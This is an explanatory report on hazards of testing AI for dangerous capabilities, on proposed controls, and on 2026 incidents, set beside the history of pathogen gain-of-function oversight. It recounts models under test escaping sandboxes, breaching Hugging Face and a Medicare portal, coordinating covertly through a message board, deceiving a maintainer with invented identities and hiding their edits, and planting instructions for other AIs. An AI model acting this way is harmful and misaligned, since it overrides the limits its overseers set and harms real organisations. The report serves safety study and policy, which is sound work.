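# Risk assessment, certification and information controls for dangerous AI evaluations

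## How tests for dangerous AI abilities can cause harm

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to include and how closely to guard it against theft. They need such tests because general-purpose models acquire their abilities in training, and developers often find out what those abilities are only afterwards.

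Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this kind of testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and they named nine abilities to look for. Some have an obvious use in an attack, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. Others would matter most if a model escaped its operators' control, such as deceiving people, recognising that it is being tested, or copying itself to other computers and earning money to keep running there. Separate tests, called alignment evaluations, measure whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without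 being misaligned, for example if it obediently helps a criminal.

Evaluators cannot test whether a model could start an epidemic by letting it try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual alternative. Evaluators set a threshold, which is a level of ability that could enable severe harm, and estimate how close the model is to it by scoring the model on proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act. Because developers cannot test continuously, they set a warning level below the threshold so that a model does not cross the threshold unnoticed between rounds of testing.

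*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several kinds of test used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The tests that need the fewest resources are sets of questions, with answers marked by a second AI model against experts' grading notes. A round of these takes a few days. In agent tests, the model works alone through many steps with software tools, often on a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find something hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe how far the model will help with each step of an activity, such as a particular crime. In a human uplift study, researchers give people a task and compare those who have the model's help with those who have only existing tools such as internet search. The most thorough rounds, with full expert probing and sometimes an uplift study, can take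 several weeks.

The evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test, is often the developer's own staff, who know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, Meta tested its own coding model for biological knowledge and found it no better than comparable open models. Independent organisations also run tests, as ARC Evals did on GPT-4 and Claude before their wide release. Governments started later, with very unequal funding. AISI has £360 million in public money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an international network of such bodies, which has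 ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union.

### Why evaluators switch off safeguards

A publicly released model refuses many harmful requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, block others. If an evaluator tests that version, a low score may show only that the safeguards worked during the test, not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or who stole the model and removed them. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful-only" version of the model alongside the one they will deploy, the ability to turn the safeguards off, and access to fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it is standard to run tests of hacking ability without cyber safeguards.

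Removing safeguards does not reveal everything a model can do, so evaluators also use elicitation, which means prompting, tools or further training meant to draw out the most a model is capable of. AISI rewords prompts, adjusts settings such as how varied the answers are, and fine-tunes on questions from the field under test. It also builds scaffolding, software around the model that may give it internet access or query it repeatedly and process the answers. The gains can be large, and researchers may find them long after a model is built. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues cited this case in warning that a model may have abilities nobody has noticed. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but failing to find one is much weaker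 evidence that it is absent, so evaluators keep trying. AISI acknowledged that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come near the most that a motivated attacker might get from a model.

The same effort also makes the test riskier, because an evaluator who succeeds holds a model that is more capable of harm than the one the developer supplied and has fewer safeguards. AISI acknowledged that evaluators' work might produce systems that pose higher risks than the originals and need correspondingly stronger protection.

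### Four hazards

Shevlane and colleagues wrote the first list of ways that testing AI for dangerous abilities could cause harm. Its four entries differ considerably in how the harm would occur.

The first concern is that evaluators could spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development. To measure how well a model can help with an attack, evaluators have to describe an effective attack, find prompts that produce it and record that it worked. The description, the prompts and the record are also useful to an attacker.

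Sharing evaluation results can also increase competitive pressure between developers. A developer that sees a rival's results before a model is released learns what product is coming and may learn that it is behind. It may then rush its own release and spend less time on safety. Scores on dangerous tasks tend to track a model's general ability, so even a table of hacking scores can give rivals commercially useful information. This argument rests on reasoning about incentives rather than a recorded case, but Shevlane and colleagues sketched a policy in response for what developers should tell one another. Developers would report unexpected alignment problems promptly, with only a high-level account of how they trained the model unless the training method itself caused the problem. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed a threshold, set high enough to reveal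 little, and would withhold the details until release.

A third hazard is that models score better on a test without becoming safer. Once a test is widely available, developers can train a model to pass it, and the score then no longer indicates risk. This can happen by accident, when test questions posted online end up in the next model's training data, or on purpose, as when Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits in tests but not on the road. Keeping some tests private helps, but a subtler version of the problem would remain even if every test stayed secret. If developers repeatedly discard models that fail and keep those that pass, they may come to favour training methods that produce models which only look safe when tested.

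The last hazard is harm during the test itself. Evaluations often expose a model to the outside world. When ARC Evals tested GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. Shevlane and colleagues considered distress to such workers the more ordinary risk; at the extreme, a badly run test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet could end with the model doing so. Harm during testing was for some years the most hypothetical of these hazards, but AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in a cyber test acted without authorisation against real people and organisations.

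### Four kinds of hazardous information

The danger of spreading capabilities is partly an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Shevlane and colleagues divided the material that evaluators produce into results, datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models.

Evaluation results can be hazardous even when they don't reveal a method. If an evaluator announced that a model had found a new way to break into power-station controls, a hostile government would learn from the announcement alone that the goal was achievable and worth funding. Shevlane and colleagues drew an analogy to the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was said to be that it was possible.

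Evaluation datasets are dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. For example, a set of questions and correct answers about troubleshooting work with a dangerous virus, used to test one model, can also be used to train another. Meta's preparedness report reflects this by keeping some tests public and making private those that map directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

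Elicitation techniques carry over from one model to another. A prompt or fine-tuning recipe that makes one model write working attack code may do the same for a similar model in someone else's hands. Shevlane and colleagues urged the most caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that drew comments from more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, calls for more reliable methods of eliciting dangerous capabilities, which it considers necessary for assessing certain hazards. It also warns that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". In practice the two are hard to separate, because a more reliable elicitation method usually also gets more out of the model. The record of a test can also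 give a technique away. Full transcripts let outsiders check a developer's reported results and catch misleading ones, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that they might also reveal hazardous information, and suggests redacting whatever is not central to the findings.

Trained models are the most concentrated form of the hazard. Researchers might fine-tune a model on virology until it gives expert help with a pathogen, to learn how far such training can go. Anyone who stole the model file could then get that help without needing the researchers' dataset or skill.

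### Original work and the gain-of-function comparison

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished between two ways of training models to have dangerous capabilities, though later discussion has often blurred the distinction. In the first, researchers simply follow off-the-shelf methods, such as fine-tuning an existing model in a standard way. In the second, producing the dangerous capability would itself be a research contribution that an academic conference might accept. Shevlane and colleagues called only the second "arguably comparable" to gain-of-function research in virology, and added that it might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

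Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Many such experiments are harmless. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an online forum post, cites the example of altering influenza B, which infects only humans and harbour seals, so that it can infect rabbits in a laboratory. The disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible, more virulent or harder to treat, and some governments restrict them.

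The line that Shevlane and colleagues drew depends on originality, which is not the same as danger. They seem to assume that a researcher who follows a published method adds little to what anyone else could do. That is a fair assumption for a model that anyone can download, but a poor one for an unreleased model that only the developer and a few evaluators can access, because standard fine-tuning of it may produce something no outsider could make. They partly allowed for this by saying that the comparison applies especially when the resulting model is highly capable and general-purpose.

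Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues used the term "gain-of-function" more broadly in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in November 2023 by their employer, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. They wrote that both dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations can be gain-of-function work, because evaluators elicit dangerous capabilities in a controlled setting, and they set no condition about originality. One objection to this broad usage, made by a commenter under the forum post, is that all technological development gives matter some new function, and what counts is how dangerous the function is. A rule that covered every elicitation exercise would also cover much routine testing of weak models.

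### Three tools

Shevlane and colleagues mostly asked for caution, with safety protocols "where necessary". Sharkey and colleagues proposed three requirements: risk assessment, certification and information controls. A pre-experiment risk assessment is a documented judgement, made before a test starts, of what harm the test could cause, what evaluators would learn from it and on what conditions it may run. It mainly addresses harm during the test and the decision to create a dangerous model, since evaluators can still change or drop the plan. Certification is an official finding that an evaluator meets set criteria, and it becomes a licence when the law forbids the work without it. It addresses the same dangers by keeping out careless or underqualified people, who might also mishandle sensitive material afterwards. Information controls are rules on who may see, hold or publish models, test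 sets, methods and results. They address the spread of dangerous capabilities most directly. They can also reduce competitive pressure by keeping results from rivals, and secret test sets make it harder to train a model to the test. Sharkey and colleagues wanted evaluators to be able to report results to regulators "and not necessarily to AI system developers". None of the three requirements addresses the gradual selection of models that only look safe.

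Sharkey and colleagues would have applied the requirements only to models considerably larger, and therefore riskier, than those of 2023, so as not to hamper a young field. Their concern was that later models would come closer to copying themselves or deceiving their evaluators. In 2026, an agent under test invented false identities to deceive a real software maintainer, so waiting is now hard to justify, at least for tests of the most capable models. Sharkey and colleagues also argued that a test may not be worth the risk it adds unless a worrying result triggers some action, such as a halt to training or release. A risk assessment limited to the laboratory would miss this, because it would not cover what the developer or a regulator will do with the result.

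### An accurate test and a safe test

Rules for making an evaluation accurate are different from rules for making it safe to run. The two are easy to confuse because "safety evaluation" normally means a test of the model's safety and implies nothing about the safety of the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers how to design, run and report tests so that their results are accurate, because a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the test behind it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) covers how to run tests safely. After pausing its highest-risk cyber tests, AISI tightened the limits on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.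 Shevlane and colleagues had already separated safety from accuracy in 2023, listing "safe to implement" apart from the qualities that make a set of tests comprehensive and easy to interpret.

Some measures make a test both more accurate and safer. Checking that a task has a legitimate solution, for example, makes the score more reliable and avoids leaving the model with only illegitimate options. But accuracy and safety often conflict. Open internet access makes a hacking test more realistic, because a human attacker would have it, but it also puts real targets within the model's reach. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI instead had other language models simulate the whole scenario, so that no action reached a real system, while switching off the filters on OpenAI's model. The test still showed clearly that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised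 attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Simulation works well for testing what a model will attempt, but it gives weaker evidence about whether an attack would succeed, because a language model invents the target's response.

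## The evaluation accidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI models being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked the systems of real organisations on several occasions. Containment, meaning the technical limits that keep a model from affecting anything outside the test, failed differently at each of the three. OpenAI's models broke through it, Anthropic's models found an open connection that nobody had noticed, and AISI had left the internet open on purpose. Most of the evidence comes from the three organisations' own reports.

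### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. In July 2026 it was running these tests in-house on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, as is usual in such tests. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had reached the internet and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

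Warning signs had been accumulating for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the conduct began in training runs. On 8 May an agent that needed material from the internet tried and failed to get around a block on access. Four days later another agent left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working separately. By 26 May some of them were reaching the internet without permission. Around the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access.

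The behaviour then appeared in the evaluation itself. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised on 27 June that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept using the service heavily for another week, which caused an outage on 4 July.

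On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, found that the agents had compromised the service at administrator level, and took it offline. It removed the exposed credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to the internet and rebuilt the message board. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although one internal team had seen it in May and the June responders had recognised it.

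The restart is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June, because by the time of the restart OpenAI had proof that its models had taken over part of its own infrastructure. It fixed the flaws in the service that the agents had already used, but did not treat the episode as evidence of what the same models would try next. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one.

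The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its live servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company publicly blamed an autonomous AI agent, said it did not know which model was behind it, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The announcement came on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

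OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. The discovery began with an alert on 19 July that the agents were still attacking systems inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and learned that some of them matched credentials stolen in the intrusion. OpenAI made the connection public the next day. It also commissioned an outside review of the models' behaviour, but the review covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

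### The Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government system in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the breach to 18 June, which is consistent with the same event in American time.

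OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

This accident belongs less clearly with the others. OpenAI said in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models accessed the government sites "during internal training and evaluation", a phrase that covers both training runs and evaluations. As in the ExploitGym tests, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, but its task was ordinary research. The case is therefore weak evidence about dangerous capability evaluations in particular. It does show that a rule limited to hacking tests would miss some of the danger, because an agent with internet access may attack a system during a task that nobody would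 classify as hazardous.

Notification took far longer than it had with Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia almost a month later, on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

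The prime minister made the matter public in late September. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI conceded it should have done more to notify and work with the government promptly. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate and recommended considering mandatory reporting. The reviewers also criticised the government's own procedures, which worked for malicious attacks but not for a novel incident of this kind.

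On 2 October ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported another Australian victim. Two weeks later *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them. Any count of these accidents is therefore provisional, and the low number known at the time is weak evidence of how often they happened.

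### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. All six runs were capture-the-flag tests in an environment from Irregular, an outside company that works with Anthropic on evaluations.

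The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had a live connection, which neither company knew about. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information.

The most serious harm came from a test whose fictional target happened to share a name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

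Claude Mythos 5 caused wider but less severe damage in a different test. It published malicious software on a public registry, where the package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because it took the 2026 date on its systems as proof.

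The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model. Unable to reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped only after the break-in, when it worked out that the application had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic noted that this was the newest of the three models and that the pattern was consistent with improvement, but three uncontrolled cases cannot show a trend.

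Anthropic's explanation changed over the following month. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had false information about where they were. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was also blaming the models' motivated reasoning, by which they explained away signs that the internet was real, and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because the false prompt explains why Claude began each attack but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company.

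The company had stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

### AISI's cyber test

On 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its incidents, Mythos 5 began to act against real people and organisations in a test run by AISI. OpenAI's disclosure had been public for four days, but Anthropic had not yet disclosed its own incidents. Anthropic's report of 30 July mentions no warning to other evaluators using the model.

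The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking exercises. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off by AISI. It also allowed access to the open internet, partly so that agents could download tools. AISI later counted 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

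Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, or about one in five, against one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not give a reliable rate for either model. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The figures are also hard to compare with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and Anthropic had not meant to.

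In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people harmful files and messages, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

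On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed that data was leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the problem had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran.

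AISI attributed the behaviour to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, errors in some of the prompts, the open internet connection and the lack of instructions about what was off limits. Its most important admission was that it had considered the internet connection an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The judgment may have been reasonable for those earlier models, but the danger grew with each new model that AISI put into the set-up, so the judgment could become wrong without any change to the set-up itself.

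### What the controls missed

Impossible or seemingly impossible tasks contributed to the accidents at all three organisations. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. At AISI, errors in some prompts led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic's models searched elsewhere when they could not reach their simulated targets. Checking the tasks beforehand would prevent only some of this misbehaviour. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. At OpenAI, many agents that already had the correct answer kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more.

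Monitoring was weakest in the evaluations where models were least restrained. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents with a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimated that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate the system's effectiveness, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran but mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards. It acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

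The evaluators also gave their agents poor instructions. AISI did not tell its agents what they must not do online. Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, when it could have told Claude not to use the internet. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. Such instructions take little effort and may prevent many accidents, but an evaluator cannot rely on them for containment. At Hugging Face, some agents declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical, but others continued.

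According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the models' power. But Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an AI agent before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, and AISI does not sell models.

The Hugging Face accident happened at a developer and the GitHub one at a government evaluator, so neither commercial pressure nor a lack of public oversight can explain both. AISI exists to find this kind of danger, but it still relied on an outdated judgement. The Medicare case in the table differs from the others because it may have happened in training.

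| Case | Known beforehand | Who could have stopped the work | What limited the damage | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face: in-house evaluation, breach on 11–13 July | Forbidden internet access in late May; an alert on 27 June; the compromise of an internal service, found on 5 July | On-call staff on 27 June; those who approved the restart on 7 July | Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
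| Medicare portal: OpenAI training or evaluation, 19 June in Australia | An OpenAI team had seen other agents reach the internet without permission in late May | OpenAI, if it had noticed the agent's conduct during the run | No known intervention; OpenAI found no access to patient records | Services Australia received an email on 10 September; the prime minister's office learned nine days later, and the public in late September |
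| Anthropic: evaluations in a partner's environment, from April | Neither company knew that the internet connection was open | Anthropic or Irregular, by checking the connection or watching the runs | The registry removed the malicious software; one model stopped by itself | Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July; it told the public on 30 July |
| AISI: government evaluation, 25–28 July | AISI knew the internet was open and had accepted the risk for earlier models; OpenAI's disclosure was public | AISI's evaluation and security teams | A maintainer refused the code; a member of the public opened suspicious code in isolation; AISI ended the runs | AISI told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and also contacted other affected parties |

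## How gain-of-function research on pathogens is overseen

Biologists have worked under formal safety rules for far longer than AI evaluators have. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced guidelines for work with recombinant DNA nearly 50 years ago, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). The US government added special oversight of gain-of-function research after a dispute over two influenza papers in 2011, and has revised it several times since. The American system has counterparts to all three tools that Sharkey and colleagues proposed for AI evaluations. Officials review risky projects before funding them, other rules govern which laboratories and people may handle dangerous pathogens, and the government has occasionally tried to limit what scientists publish.

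### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that by 2011 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September that year, the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had mutated the virus so that it could pass between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in influenza research. He called the experiment "stupid" and its result "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result with less virulent strains. NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

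The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, for review. The board had no legal power to stop publication or demand changes. In December 2011 it voted unanimously to recommend that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board worried mainly that someone might use those details to make a weapon, and less about accidents in laboratories that copied the work. Withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission to a journal was unprecedented, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

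The board wanted the main finding to be public. Until then scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the board thought health officials needed to know that it could. Under its plan, the published papers would carry this warning. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, certain authorised researchers would receive the full details.

Someone would have had to decide who qualified to receive the material and then send it to them. "No agency was willing to take it on," the board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths*, and no good international channel existed. Opposition was also growing abroad. After a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of both papers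 and new data that had not been made public.

The board reversed itself on 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority now believed that the mutations did not produce a virus both highly virulent and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that the papers therefore would not help an attacker in the near term. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that withholding useful information would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

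The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the basic facts. To them, Fouchier's altered viruses seemed as virulent as the original strain, and they thought his paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve along different paths from those in the laboratory, and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. CTV News reported that one dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the meeting's agenda had not been designed for "a balanced reconsideration". He said the board had "kicked the can down the road". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later in the year.

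The board reversed its position only partly because its assessment of risk had changed. It had preferred to share the details with some people and not others, but there was no way to do this, so it had to choose between publishing everything and suppressing the results. Both the majority and the dissenters called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with those who needed them. The board also recommended that officials identify such problems early in a project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript, and this recommendation influenced later policy much more than the first.

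### From a funding pause to a funding ban

The government issued its first general policy on dual-use biology in the same month as the board's reversal. It applied to federally funded projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could have any of seven listed effects, such as making the pathogen more transmissible. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments but held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as much less dangerous work.

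The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, added a stricter framework for H5N1 in 2013. It required officials above the funding agency to review certain proposals, which could go ahead only if they met a list of criteria. Epstein considers one criterion the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle: scientists should create a dangerous virus only if something like it could arise naturally. Otherwise the experiment would be the most likely source of the disease it was supposed to help prevent.

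In 2014 government laboratories had a series of accidents with pathogens. They shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of inactivated ones, found smallpox vials that they should have removed or destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild influenza culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but in October the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible between mammals. An NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

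HHS lifted its own pause in December 2017, when it adopted a review framework based on White House guidance. The framework covered projects expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that would probably be highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It applied regardless of which organism the scientists started with, but exempted surveillance and vaccine development. No other department set up such a review, so the pause stayed in force for the rest of the government.

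A 2024 White House policy ended those exemptions and extended review to pathogens likely to cause moderate disease. It covered more studies than before, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. The policy also dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Epstein found this hard to explain and warned that scientists could now justify almost any risk by citing the unknown future value of basic knowledge.

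The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it, and in June NIH suspended funding for the research that the order called dangerous. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the order was so vague that it could stop fairly safe and useful studies. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026.

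### A proposal under the 2026 policy

Earlier policies let officials weigh the risks and benefits of each project. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) instead bars federal funding for an entire category, "dangerous gain-of-function research", and requires special review for research that might fall into it. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some kinds of research are "too risky to pursue", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

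Suppose that a university virologist wants a federal grant to study how an animal virus adapts to new hosts. Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the project meets either definition. Dangerous research is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
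- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing the hosts or tissues that it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. An information hazard can also count. Research is potentially dangerous if it "could potentially" lead to one of the same outcomes with the same kind of consequences. Under the policy, this means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk", so the virologist may struggle to tell a project that the government would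 review from one that it would never fund.

If the virologist states in writing that the project meets neither definition, it can continue through the ordinary grant process. Federal reviewers may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year. If the project might meet one of the definitions, the virologist and the university's review entity carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying. The review entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A designated university official also certifies that the application is accurate.

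The funding agency checks the virologist's answer. If it is considering a grant for potentially dangerous work, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that no dangerous research takes place, rather than set out a safe way to do such research. It must also add safeguards such as cybersecurity and restricted access to laboratories and materials.

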